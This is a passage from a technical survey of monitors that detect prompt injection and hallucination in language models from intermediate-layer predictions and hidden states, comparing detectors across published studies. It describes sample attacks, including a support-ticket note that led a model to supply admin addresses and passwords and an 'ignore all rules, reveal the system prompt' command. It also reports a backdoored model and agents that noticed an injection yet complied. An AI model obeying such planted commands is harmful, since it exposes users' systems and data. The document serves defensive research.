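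Li and colleagues use this number to weaken suspect layers during text generation, but do not test it as a warning score. The number also compares layers with one another instead of with the output, so a steady drift in predictions from "Rome" to "Paris" would give positive values throughout, even though the early layers disagreed with the final answer.

### Choosing layers, positions and words

Early layers mostly predict common words, so a detector based on divergence can often leave them out. It can also leave out the final layer, whose divergence from itself is always zero. No layer in between is generally best. *PIShield* (2025), which detects injections by classifying hidden states, found low error rates at certain intermediate and later layers of every model it tested, but its best results did not come from the final layer.

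A builder needs labelled faults to find which layer best separates them from clean inputs. A detector that uses that layer therefore depends on known attacks, even if its final step uses only clean examples. Using many layers avoids having to choose one. In an offline test on a subtraction dataset, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports that one detector of unusual activations had an average AUROC of 0.918 when it used single layers and 1.000 when it combined them. Neighbouring layers carry much the same information, so a builder can save work by reading only some of them. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, read eight evenly spaced layers, including the first and the last.

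Which token to check depends on the fault. For an injected prompt, the natural choice is the last prompt token, where the model predicts the start of its answer and the detector can still block the answer. A hallucination may appear anywhere in the answer. In "The capital of France is Rome", for example, only the last word is wrong. The prediction for the first token of a recalled fact also tends to settle at a later layer than the predictions for the others, so a detector should compare first tokens only with other first tokens.

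Averaging over a long answer can hide a single bad token. If 39 tokens have a divergence of 0.1 nats and one has 3.0, the mean is 0.17, the same as for an answer in which every token is slightly above normal. The maximum would expose the bad token, but long answers have more chances to produce a high maximum, so it should be compared with the maximum in clean answers of similar length. Research on entropy in the final output also supports using more than the mean. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shape and tail of the distribution of token entropies each carry information about hallucination that the mean does not.

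The mean also discards order. Entropies of 2.0, 1.6, 1.7 and 1.1 at four successive tokens mostly fall, but they have the same mean as the reversed sequence, which mostly rises. Kendall's τ measures this trend as the share of token pairs in which entropy rises minus the share in which it falls. It is −0.67 for the first sequence (one rising pair and five falling) and +0.67 for its reverse. Nikolenko and colleagues found that features like τ separated jailbreak prompts from safe ones better than means and variances did. Their formula for reading a layer leaves out the model's final normalisation. Without it, a longer hidden-state vector gives a sharper distribution, so anyone who copies the formula will get entropies that partly reflect vector length.

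The last choice is which words to compare. On a multiple-choice task, it is safer to keep each answer option's probability as a share of the full vocabulary than to rescale the options' probabilities to sum to one, because rescaling can hide an attack. Suppose an injected command makes the model print "NONE", and its final output gives that word a probability of 0.99, Paris 0.007, Lyon 0.002 and Rome 0.001. After rescaling, the three cities again have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with no trace of the attack. On a two-option task, the difference between the options' log-probabilities has the same weakness.

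Options that span several tokens cause another problem. Pettyjohn and colleagues score each option by its first token, which works for "Paris" and "Rome" but would give "New York" and "New Delhi" the same score if both began with the token "New".

Free text has no fixed set of options. A builder can keep the few hundred most probable tokens in the final output, as Pettyjohn and colleagues do in one version of their lens training, but a layer's most probable token may not be among them. Adding the layer's own top tokens helps, as does grouping all remaining probability into a single "other" entry. Grouping never raises the divergence, so the full divergence is at least as large as the value computed on the shorter list.

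### Putting the layers on a common scale

Divergences differ greatly in size from layer to layer. Suppose clean prompts average 6 nats at layer 2, with a standard deviation of 1, and 0.3 nats at layer 28, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A new prompt scores 7 and 0.7. The larger rise in nats is at layer 2, but the one at layer 28 is much more unusual. The usual correction subtracts the clean mean and divides by the clean standard deviation:

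z(l) = ( s(l) − mean(l) ) / sd(l)

Here s(l) is the layer's raw score. The new prompt gets z = 1 at layer 2 and z = 4 at layer 28. The mean and standard deviation must come from clean text similar to what the detector will process in use, or an ordinary change of subject will look like a fault.

Simply adding up the z values counts the same evidence several times, because neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, handle this with a Mahalanobis distance:

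D = √( (z − z̄)ᵀ · P · (z − z̄) )

The vector z holds one score per layer, z̄ is its mean on clean inputs, and P is the inverse of the layers' covariance matrix on those inputs. If two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.9 and both are 2 standard deviations above their means, D is 2.05, compared with 2.83 for independent layers, because the second score adds little information. If one is 2 standard deviations above its mean and the other is 2 below, D is 8.94, because the two scores normally rise and fall together.

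Min and colleagues have only 200 clean examples for 28 to 48 layers, too few to estimate every correlation between layers reliably. They therefore use Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance matrix towards a simpler one. Their raw scores come from changes in the hidden state between layers rather than from predictions, but the same calculation works for divergences between each layer's prediction and the final output.

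### Deciding from clean examples alone

A one-class detector needs only examples the builder considers normal. D is one such detector, since a large value means an input is far from the clean average. Belrose and colleagues used two others, isolation forest and local outlier factor (LOF).

An isolation forest separates the clean examples with random splits. Each tree picks a random feature and a random value within that feature's range, splits the examples there, and repeats until each example is alone or the tree reaches a set depth. Unusual examples tend to need fewer splits. The forest scores a new input by averaging the number of splits on its path through each tree.

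The method is limited because its cuts always fall within the range of the clean data. If the clean scores are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, a new score of 2.0 falls on the same side of every cut as 1.2, so it gets the same result. The forest works better when an input is extreme on many features at once.

LOF compares how crowded the surroundings of a new input are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. Here is the calculation for the same three clean scores and the new score of 2.0, using two neighbours:

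1. For each clean score, find the distance to its second-nearest neighbour. This is 0.2 for the score 1.0, 0.1 for 1.1 and 0.2 for 1.2. Call it the score's radius.
2. Average each clean score's distances to its two neighbours, but replace any distance shorter than the neighbour's radius with that radius. This stops nearly identical examples from producing enormous densities. For 1.0 and for 1.2, the average is (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. For 1.1, both neighbours are 0.1 away but have a radius of 0.2, so the average is 0.2.
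3. Take one divided by this average as the density: 6.667 for 1.0 and 1.2, and 5 for 1.1.
4. Do the same for the new score. Its neighbours are 1.2 and 1.1, at distances of 0.8 and 0.9, so the average is 0.85 and the density is 1.176.
5. Divide the neighbours' average density by the new score's density: 5.833 / 1.176 = 4.96.

A factor near 1 means that the input's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours'. A new score of 1.15 would get a factor of 0.875, while a score of 2.0 would clearly stand out. LOF can handle a mixture of tasks because it compares each input only with its neighbours. If clean sentiment prompts form a tight cluster and clean mathematics prompts a loose one, the same distance raises the factor more near the sentiment prompts.

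With real trajectories, each point has many features instead of one, so the builder should standardise them to keep any single feature from dominating the distances. Pettyjohn and colleagues do this, then fit LOF with 20 neighbours and isolation forests of 200 trees, averaging the forests' scores over five random seeds. Twenty neighbours is also the default for *sklearn.neighbors.LocalOutlierFactor* in the Python library scikit-learn. Its "novelty" setting is off by default and must be turned on to score new inputs.

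One-class methods flag unusual scores without distinguishing high from low. In the worked example, a new score of 0.2 also gets a factor of 4.96, although a low divergence means that the layers agree unusually well. These methods also flag rare but harmless inputs and miss attacks that produce ordinary trajectories. If the clean set contains more than a few similar, undetected attacks, new attacks like them will fall in a dense region and LOF will pass them.

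The model's normal behaviour may itself be faulty. One Llama-3 model that Min and colleagues tested had a planted trigger, but it behaved as if triggered even on clean inputs. Their detector could barely distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones, and it missed 77% of the attacks.

### Learning from labelled faults

A supervised classifier learns from both normal and faulty examples. The simplest common choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

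P(fault) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Here x is the list of features, w the weights and b a constant. The classifier can learn that high divergence indicates a problem at layer 20 but not at layer 5. It can also learn that late settling goes with good answers on mathematics questions, which a one-class detector cannot learn.

A detector trained for a specific fault needs labels for that fault. For injections, the builder needs matched clean and attacked prompts. For hallucinations, someone has to mark answers as right or wrong, or as supported or unsupported by a source. The choice of injection label also matters, because a detector that recognizes injections well may not detect when the model has obeyed them. Gupta and Tembey describe a comparison by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, in which classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976 when predicting whether the prompt contained an injection,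 but only 0.825 to 0.891 when predicting whether the attack had succeeded.

Supervised detectors fail mainly when the new faults, or the new clean inputs, differ from the training examples. If every attacked prompt in the training set is longer than its clean counterpart, the classifier may learn to detect length rather than attacks. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Fomin in which classifiers trained on internal activations learned to recognise the source dataset and did much worse on a dataset left out of training.

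Some methods described as training-free still use labels. Nikolenko and colleagues fit no classifier, but they need held-out labeled examples to learn whether entropy rises or falls on harmful prompts. It falls in the Llama and Qwen models they tested and rises in Gemma, so guessing the direction for a new model could produce a detector that ranks safe prompts as more dangerous than harmful ones.

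A builder who has only a few dozen known attacks will usually get better results by fitting a one-class detector and saving the attacks to test it. If the builder has thousands of varied examples of a fault, a classifier will probably detect that fault more accurately, and a one-class detector can run alongside it to look for new faults.

### The procedure and its running cost

The following pseudocode computes Jensen-Shannon divergences at the last prompt token and fits LOF to clean prompts.

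```
FIT (once, on clean prompts)
  for each clean prompt i:
      run the model and keep the last token's hidden states
      p = the model's final distribution
      for each chosen layer l:
          q = lens(hidden state l)
          s[i, l] = JS(p, q)
  for each chosen layer l:
      mean[l], sd[l] = mean and standard deviation of s[:, l]
      z[:, l] = (s[:, l] - mean[l]) / sd[l]
  detector = LOF(20 neighbours, novelty on), fitted to z
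  threshold = value chosen on other clean prompts

RUN (for each new prompt)
  compute s[l] for the chosen layers as above
  z[l] = (s[l] - mean[l]) / sd[l]
  factor = detector's outlier factor for z
  if factor > threshold: hold the prompt for review
  else: let the model answer
```

A detector that uses the whole trajectory takes log-probabilities of the answer options as input instead of the divergences. A supervised detector uses a classifier instead of LOF, and fitting it also requires faulty prompts and labels. The outlier scores in scikit-learn have a reversed sign, so lower values are more abnormal.

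Most of the extra computation comes from the unembedding. In Llama-3-8B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so decoding one layer at one position takes about 525 million multiplications. Running the model itself takes roughly 8 billion per token. Decoding all 31 intermediate layers adds about 16 billion, twice as many as running the model. Doing this only at the last token of a 1,000-token prompt increases total computation by 0.2%, but doing it at every token triples the total. Decoding eight intermediate layers at every token increases it by about half. A full tuned lens adds little more, since its translators take only about 17 million multiplications per layer.

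Memory can become a problem before computing time does. Storing all 32 distributions as 32-bit numbers takes about 16 megabytes per token, or 16 gigabytes for a 1,000-token answer. The detector should compute each score as soon as it has the distributions and then discard them. A method that reads only hidden states avoids the unembedding. With such a method, Min and colleagues measured throughput within 0.1% of the unmonitored model's.

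## Detecting prompt injection

Belrose and colleagues introduced the idea of detecting prompt injections from layer-by-layer predictions in a 2023 experiment on Pythia 12B. The experiment produced several near-perfect detection scores, and later work still uses its design. The results are now mostly of historical interest, because the model is weak by current standards and the attack was a single fixed sentence.

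### One injected sentence on nine tasks

The experiment used nine multiple-choice tasks. Five are classification tasks, each with a short, fixed list of answers: SST-2 (film-review sentiment), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing). ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and SciQ contain science questions, each with its own answer options. MC TACO tests common sense about time, such as how long an event usually lasts.

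Belrose and colleagues ran Pythia on each few-shot prompt with and without the appended command to print a randomly chosen wrong answer. They used the answer log-probabilities from every layer as input to two anomaly detectors, an isolation forest and local outlier factor (LOF), both fitted only on clean prompts. They tested the detectors on a mix of injected prompts and held-out clean prompts, and the published figures pool ten random splits of the data.

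They also tested a baseline that uses only one layer, the simplified relative Mahalanobis distance (SRM), which Bai and colleagues proposed in 2022. SRM measures how far the hidden state at the middle layer lies from the hidden states of clean prompts. It uses the raw vector without decoding it into words.

In the table, each lens column gives the AUROC with LOF first and with the isolation forest second.

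| Task | Accuracy, clean → injected | Tuned lens | Logit lens | SRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67.1% → 0.0% | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 0.89 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.95 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.68 / 0.93 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 60.7% → 6.5% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.90 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 82.9% → 49.1% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.61 / 0.78 | 1.00 |
| MC TACO | F1 0.40 → 0.06 | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.68 | 1.00 |
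| ARC-Easy | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.73 / 0.59 | 0.59 / 0.53 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.80 / 0.73 | 0.57 |
| SciQ | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.64 / 0.62 | 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.75 |

The MC TACO row gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed positives and false ones.

With LOF, the tuned lens separated injected prompts from clean ones perfectly on all five classification tasks. On the other four tasks, its AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, which is better than chance, but an operator would get many false alarms or miss many attacks.

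SRM tied the better of the two tuned-lens detectors on six of the nine tasks, beat it easily on MC TACO and by a smaller margin on SciQ, and lost only on ARC-Challenge. It reached the same five perfect scores using one layer's hidden state, with no lens to train. The scores therefore do not show that disagreement between layers revealed the attack, or even that detection required a sequence of predictions.

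ARC-Challenge is the only task where the trajectory clearly provided something that SRM missed. Both lenses scored about 0.80 on it, and SRM scored 0.57. Belrose and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that combining the two methods would work better than using either alone, because SRM uses thousands of numbers from one layer while the trajectory uses a few numbers from every layer.

### The same attack on newer and larger models

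In August 2026, Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. They kept the nine tasks and added LogiQA, a set of logical-reasoning questions. They included no worked examples in the prompts and placed the injected sentence just before the word "Answer:". They used 1,000 questions per task on the two smaller models (872 for SST-2) and 200 on the largest, and set aside half of the clean trajectories to fit the detector.

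The next table gives mean AUROCs with LOF. The low-rank lens is a version of the tuned lens that the same researchers designed to use fewer computing resources on large models, trained here on a mixture of probable and sampled tokens. The figures for the other five tasks are calculated here from the two published means.

| Model | Lens | Five classification tasks | Other five tasks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
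| GPT-2 Small | Logit | 0.995 | 0.693 | 0.844 |
| GPT-2 Small | Full tuned | 0.992 | 0.700 | 0.846 |
| GPT-2 Small | Low-rank tuned | 0.997 | 0.671 | 0.834 |
| Llama-3-8B | Logit | 0.995 | 0.845 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3-8B | Full tuned | 0.997 | 0.799 | 0.898 |
| Llama-3-8B | Low-rank tuned | 0.997 | 0.789 | 0.893 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Logit | 0.999 | 0.725 | 0.862 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Low-rank tuned | 0.997 | 0.781 | 0.889 |

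Every lens, including the logit lens, scored above 0.99 on the classification tasks at every model size. Most of the weak results came from the knowledge tasks (the two ARC sets, SciQ and LogiQA), where no lens did well.

The logit lens result differs sharply from the one on Pythia, where its LOF scores on the same five tasks average only 0.74. Pettyjohn and colleagues suggest that the large gap between the tuned and logit lenses is specific to Pythia models. A difference in method may also have contributed, because Pettyjohn and colleagues standardised every feature before fitting LOF, whereas Belrose and colleagues describe no such step. Unscaled features can distort LOF's distances but not an isolation forest's splits. With an isolation forest, the logit lens averaged 0.89 on Pythia and the tuned lens 0.99, so scaling could explain only part of the gap.

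At 8 billion parameters, the logit lens had the highest mean AUROC over all ten tasks, 0.920 against 0.898 for the full tuned lens. The trained lenses in this comparison used an earlier training schedule than those in the rest of the study, so their final versions might do somewhat better. At 70 billion parameters, the low-rank lens beat the logit lens, with 0.80 against 0.68 on ARC-Easy and 0.67 against 0.56 on SciQ. But with only about 100 held-out clean prompts per task, an AUROC near 0.7 has a 95% margin of roughly 0.06 to 0.07 either way. These results give a builder little reason to train a lens for attacks of this kind before trying the logit lens.

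Pettyjohn and colleagues also computed the prediction depth under each lens on the same prompts. On GPT-2, the low-rank lenses came within one layer of the full tuned lens on 69 to 77% of examples. The logit lens did so on 45%, and its depths had essentially no rank correlation with the full lens's (−0.08). Yet the logit lens and the full lens detected attacks about equally well. On these tasks, then, a detector can succeed without accurately tracking the model's provisional answer, presumably because the injected sentence changes the readings so much that even an inaccurate lens can detect the change.

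### Whether detection follows the attack's success

A detector that responds to the model changing its answer should do better where the attack works better. Consistent with this, Belrose and colleagues reported that detection was nearly perfect on tasks where the injection drove accuracy well below random guessing, and still much better than chance where the injection only partly succeeded.

BoolQ, MNLI, QNLI and QQP fit this description. SST-2 does not, because the attack left accuracy at 49.1%, about chance for a two-label task, and detection was still perfect. MC TACO does not fit either, because the attack removed 85% of the model's F1 score but the better tuned-lens detector reached only 0.74. The attack also removed a larger share of the model's accuracy on ARC-Easy than on SST-2 (56% against 41%), but was much harder to detect on ARC-Easy.

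Accuracy measures an attack's success only indirectly, since the model might have chosen the planted answer without the attack. Pettyjohn and colleagues measured success directly, as the share of examples on which the attack changed the model's answer to the planted option. The median over tasks was 93% for Llama-3-8B and 100% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The attack may therefore have succeeded on the knowledge tasks too, with the detectors missing it, but these medians don't establish that.

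These medians don't establish that. The median across ten tasks could be 93% even if success were much lower on four of them, and those could be the four knowledge tasks. The larger model's median of 100% is slightly more informative, because it requires complete success, up to rounding, on at least six tasks. At least one of those must be outside the five easy tasks, but it could be MC TACO. Pettyjohn and colleagues publish no success rates for individual tasks, so the original claim remains unresolved.

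They also give no success rate for GPT-2 Small, a base model without instruction training, although the classification attacks on it were just as easy to detect. If GPT-2 mostly ignored the command, the detector must have been responding to the presence of the sentence. But a base model may also copy the quoted word simply because it has just appeared, so we can't tell from the detection scores alone which happened. A better test would compare, within one task, the detector's scores on prompts where the answer changed and prompts where it did not.

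The 2023 figures suggest that high clean accuracy may also contribute to the weak results on science questions. With the tuned lens and LOF, the AUROC fell as Pythia's clean accuracy rose, from 0.81 on ARC-Challenge (43.5% accuracy) to 0.73 on ARC-Easy (72.8%) and 0.64 on SciQ (95.5%). A model that answers a task accurately is often confident on clean prompts, so a confident planted answer may not look unusual. Three tasks are too few to establish this, and SST-2 is evidence against it because detection was perfect there despite high clean accuracy.

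### Would the final output have been enough?

If unusual confidence is enough to reveal an attack, the intermediate layers may be unnecessary. In an invented example, the final log-probabilities of "positive" and "negative" never differ by more than 2 on clean sentiment prompts and always differ by about 6 on injected ones. A detector that used only the final output would then achieve an AUROC of 1.0, and adding thirty intermediate readings could not improve it.

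Pythia's accuracy on QNLI makes this plausible. On clean prompts it was right 54.3% of the time on a two-label task, barely better than guessing, which suggests that many of its predictions were low-confidence. Under attack its accuracy was 0.0%, so it gave the planted answer every time. The final probabilities may well have shifted enough to separate the attacked prompts from the clean ones.

Neither paper reports this control. Belrose and colleagues compare two lenses and SRM, all of which use intermediate states. Pettyjohn and colleagues add the final distribution to the end of each trajectory but don't test it separately, and they leave out SRM. They say the 2023 result shows that an injection disturbs the model's intermediate computation before it disturbs the output. To support that claim, a detector would have to recognise attacks from the middle layers while the final output still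 looked normal, and neither experiment tests this.

The missing comparison takes little work. A builder can use the stored trajectories to fit one detector to the final layer's numbers, another to the intermediate layers' numbers and a third to both. The intermediate layers improve detection only if the third detector clearly outperforms the first.

*PIShield* argues that earlier layers should help because the last layer's state mainly serves to predict the next word, so it may have lost information about the prompt that would reveal an injection. This is a reasonable concern when an assistant summarises a web page, since its first word may be "The" whether or not it will later obey a planted command. The concern applies less to the multiple-choice experiments, where the attack dictates the next word.

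*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) recognises jailbreaks, a related fault, using only the output probabilities of the first few tokens. This makes the final distribution an obvious baseline for detecting injections, though the same approach may not work for them.

A text search, an even simpler method, would have caught every attack in both multiple-choice experiments, because every attacked prompt contained the same opening words. Both experiments also compared the attacked prompts only with prompts that had no extra sentence. Including prompts with a harmless sentence in the same place, such as one telling the model to print the correct answer, would have shown whether the detector responded to the hijacking or merely to an added instruction.

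One sentence also covers only a small part of what attackers write. *PIShield* lists commands to ignore earlier instructions as one of several hand-written methods. An attacker can also add the new task with no introduction, use line breaks to suggest a change of context, or falsely state that the original task is complete. Automated methods search for strings of tokens that make the model comply. The multiple-choice results provide no evidence about how a trajectory detector would do on any of these.

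A detector for varied attacks also has to compete with methods that use only the text. In *BASIS* (2026), Qin and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether a prompt contained an injection. The average AUROC across their tasks was 0.985. Their own method, which uses attention inside the model, did better. The 0.985 might not hold for other attacks, but it shows that access to hidden states does not by itself give a detector a large advantage.

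### Two thousand varied attacks

Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, published a broader comparison in October 2026. They tested two recent open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, each with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts. Every prompt consisted of a trusted task, such as "summarise this document", followed by external content. The attacks were commands inside documents, support tickets, code and similar material.

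One successful attack on Qwen used a support ticket about employees who could not submit travel expenses. The ticket contained an "internal note" with a request for administrator addresses and default account names instead of a summary, and Qwen supplied likely addresses and passwords. In a failed attack, meeting notes contained a command to ignore all rules, enter an unrestricted mode and reveal the system prompt. Qwen refused and offered to summarise the meeting.

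Gupta and Tembey had GPT-5.6-luna judge twice whether each attack had succeeded, with a further pass when the two judgments disagreed or either was doubtful. An attack counted as successful only if the response materially carried out the planted instruction, not if it merely quoted or refused it. This gave 800 successes and 1,200 failures on Qwen, and 569 successes and 1,431 failures on Gemma.

The study compared five internal signals, none of which measures divergence between a layer and the final output. The signal closest to the detectors in the earlier experiments uses the Jacobian lens. At each position it reads, the detector checks the lens's top ten words for any related to attacks. Six of the words it looks for are fixed ("fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison"), and a longer list covers ideas such as impersonating an authority or stealing data. A logistic regression,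 trained on 680 pairs of clean and injected prompts for each model, combines the counts and ranks of these words into a score.

*PIShield* trains a linear classifier on the last prompt token's hidden state at one layer, with clean and injected prompts as its examples. Attention Tracker, a method by Hung and colleagues, instead measures how much selected attention heads look at the trusted task when the model is about to answer:

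focus = A(task) / ( A(task) + A(external content) )

Here A is the attention that a head gives to each part of the prompt. If a head gives 0.3 to the task and 0.1 to the untrusted external content, its focus is 0.75. The detector's score is one minus the average focus, so it rises as attention moves towards the external content. The detector uses the heads whose focus dropped most reliably on 30 simple injections compared with 30 normal sentences. There were 19 such heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma.

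The remaining two signals are also classifiers of internal states. Role Confusion, from work by Ye and colleagues, measures how closely the model's representation of the external text resembles that of a system message, the privileged text in which an operator sets the rules. The exposure probe, from Dong, Liu and colleagues' *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), is a linear classifier that reads the hidden state just before the model starts to answer. It is trained to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection.

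The table gives AUROCs against the same 1,000 benign prompts for each model. The 95% margins are at most 0.032.

| Signal | Qwen, all attacks | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, all attacks | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian-lens words | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
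| Role Confusion | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

The Jacobian-lens detector ranked failed attacks higher than successful ones on both models. On Gemma, it detected successful attacks little better than chance. Attention Tracker ranked successful attacks higher than failed ones, and was the best of the five detectors on successful attacks in both models.

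This difference does not show in the overall AUROCs. On Qwen, the Jacobian-lens detector, *PIShield* and Attention Tracker all scored between 0.79 and 0.82. Each overall AUROC is an average of the detector's AUROCs on successful and failed attacks, weighted by the number of each. For the Jacobian lens on Qwen, that is 0.4 × 0.753 + 0.6 × 0.850 = 0.811. If 90% of the attacks had succeeded instead of 40%, the same detector would have scored 0.763 and Attention Tracker 0.923. To predict a detector's performance, an operator therefore needs to know how often attacks succeed on the model in use.

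*PIShield* reports average false-positive and false-negative rates of 0% in its own tests, which covered five datasets and eight attacks. Gupta and Tembey adapted every method to a common prompt layout and trained this one on their own examples, so their lower scores for it are not a failed replication. The lower scores do show that near-zero error on one collection of attacks may not carry over to another.

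### Recognising an injection and being steered by it

These results make more sense if detecting an injection and detecting its effect are treated as separate tasks. A model can easily recognise a blatant command to ignore all rules as an attack, which may help it refuse and may also make words such as "injection" or "fake" appear in its intermediate layers. A note that looks like a normal part of a support ticket may produce few such words and still change what the model does. A detector based on recognition would then score the failed attack higher than the successful one.

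Recognizing an injection doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse to follow it either. Gupta and Tembey cite a result from Dong and colleagues, who studied 634 steps of a Qwen3-8B agent in which their probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47.0% of these steps, the model explicitly noted the risk and then took an action that did not defend against it. In another 30.9%, it did not discuss the risk.

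The positions that the Jacobian-lens detector reads probably add to the difference between outcomes. It reads up to four positions in the external content, the start of the response and the first 20 response tokens. A model that refuses an attack often writes about it, as Qwen did when it declined to ignore its safety policies. The lens picks up words that the model is about to write, so attack-related words would appear in its readings for that reason alone. A model that obeys a planted command starts carrying it out and has less reason to mention injections. The detector also can't block an answer before generation begins, because it needs part of the response.

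Attention Tracker uses only the prompt, and it measures something closer to the attack's effect. To follow a planted command, the model needs attention heads to carry information from the external text into its answer. Gupta and Tembey argue that this is why the score correlates with successful attacks. Their explanation is consistent with Halawi and colleagues' earlier finding that late heads copy wrong labels from few-shot demonstrations. But attention to external text is normal when the task is to summarise it, and successful and failed attacks may differ in length, wording or type. The study shows only an association because it did not test the effect of changing the attention.

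Gupta and Tembey suggest that the Jacobian-lens detector and *PIShield* rank failed attacks above successful ones because they were trained on the presence of injections or on attack-related ideas. The exposure probe doesn't fit this explanation well. Like *PIShield*, it is a linear classifier of a hidden state near the end of the prompt, trained to detect whether an injection is present, but it ranked successful attacks higher on both models. The two classifiers were trained on different examples and read different layers (*PIShield* read layer 24 in Qwen and 20 in Gemma, and the exposure probe read 18 and 10), so the study can't show which difference mattered.

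*BASIS*, whose results Gupta and Tembey also report, provides better evidence of how the choice of training labels affects detection. Qin and colleagues trained two attention-based classifiers, one to recognise whether an injection was present and the other to predict whether the model would obey it. Over six models, the first had an AUROC of 1.000 for presence, but only 0.707 when its score was used to separate successful from failed attacks. The classifier trained on outcomes reached 0.953 on that task.

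Some methods measure a model's susceptibility to injection without reading its internal state. In known-answer detection, the operator tells a model to repeat a random string and ignore the text that follows. If the model follows a command in the text instead, the string is missing from its output and the detector flags the text. A model that resists the injection prints the string, so the text passes as clean. *BASIS* points out that this tests how easily an injection diverts that model, and that a negative result doesn't rule out an injection.

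The right target for a detector depends on what the operator does with an alarm. An operator screening documents before they enter a shared archive needs to find injections even if the current model would ignore them, because another model might obey. If the operator is deciding whether an agent may send an email, it matters more whether the external text is controlling the action. A detector with excellent results on a mixture of mostly failed attacks could be a poor choice for that decision.

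The figures for successful attacks also depend on how the collection was built. To obtain more successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that had worked. The strengthened versions included an added directive to treat the planted instruction as the controlling request. They make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, about 41%, so the Jacobian-lens score of 0.519 may partly reflect how the detector handles the added text. On Qwen they make up only 53 of 800 successes, and the detector still did worse on successful attacks than on failed ones.

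This comparison did not include layer-final divergence, so it is unclear which kind of attack it would detect better. If late layers overwrite the answer the model was heading towards, the divergence should be larger when an attack succeeds. But the evidence for overwriting comes from tasks with short fixed answers. In a summary, a detector might have to measure the layers throughout the answer to detect the change. Gupta and Tembey have shared their data and both models are open, so a builder could compute logit-lens divergences on the same attacks and report them separately for successful and failed attacks. Testing the final output's probabilities alongside them would also add the control missing from the multiple-choice experiments.

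## Detecting hallucinated answers

Detecting hallucinations from layer-by-layer predictions grew out of a method for preventing them. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compared the final prediction with an earlier layer's at every token and used the difference to choose the next word. Other researchers later used the same difference as a score to flag possible hallucinations.

### Correcting an answer by contrasting layers

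DoLa is based on the hypothesis that early layers favour words that fit the grammar and the topic, while later layers add facts. Chuang and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of Washington state. "Seattle" has a high probability at every layer, presumably because it is a plausible continuation. The probability of "Olympia", the right answer, rises only in the later layers. A word that gains probability late may therefore reflect a fact that those layers added.

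The method has four steps at each token:

1. Decode a set of candidate layers with the model's own unembedding.
2. Compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each candidate's prediction and the final one, and choose the layer M where it is largest: M = argmax JS(p(L), p(l)).
3. Discard every word whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top word's.
4. Score each remaining word v by log p(L)(v) − log p(M)(v), and apply softmax to the scores.

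Softmax undoes the logarithm, so a word's new probability is proportional to the ratio of its final probability to its probability at layer M. Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.5 at both layers, while "Olympia" rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The ratios are 1 and 4. If step 3 removes all other words, "Olympia" gets 0.8 and "Seattle" 0.2. Without step 3, a word that rose from 0.0001 to 0.03 would have a ratio of 300 and rank above both.

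The choice of layer is only partly automatic. For LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers, Chuang and colleagues split the candidate layers into a lower and an upper half, used only the even-numbered ones, and picked the half that performed better on validation data. On the multiple-choice tests, the highest group of layers performed best for all four model sizes, so the method contrasted the last layer with other upper layers.

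On TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's score on the strictest multiple-choice measure from 25.6% to 32.2% but lowered LLaMA-33B's from 31.7% to 30.5%. When the models wrote their own answers, DoLa raised the share that was both true and informative at all four model sizes, including from 26.9% to 40.8% for the 7B model and from 34.8% to 49.2% for the 65B model.

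DoLa's benefit has not carried over well to a newer model. Li and colleagues found that DoLa scored below ordinary decoding on Llama-3-8B on all nine measures they report, by 0.2 to 4.5 percentage points. On Llama-2-7B, it improved the four measures of factual accuracy and worsened the other five. They used default settings for every method, so a better choice of candidate layers might reduce the losses.

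Even where DoLa works, it does not identify which answers were wrong. Step 2 always returns a layer, whether the largest divergence is 0.01 or 0.6 nats, and no step checks whether that divergence is large enough to justify distrusting the output.

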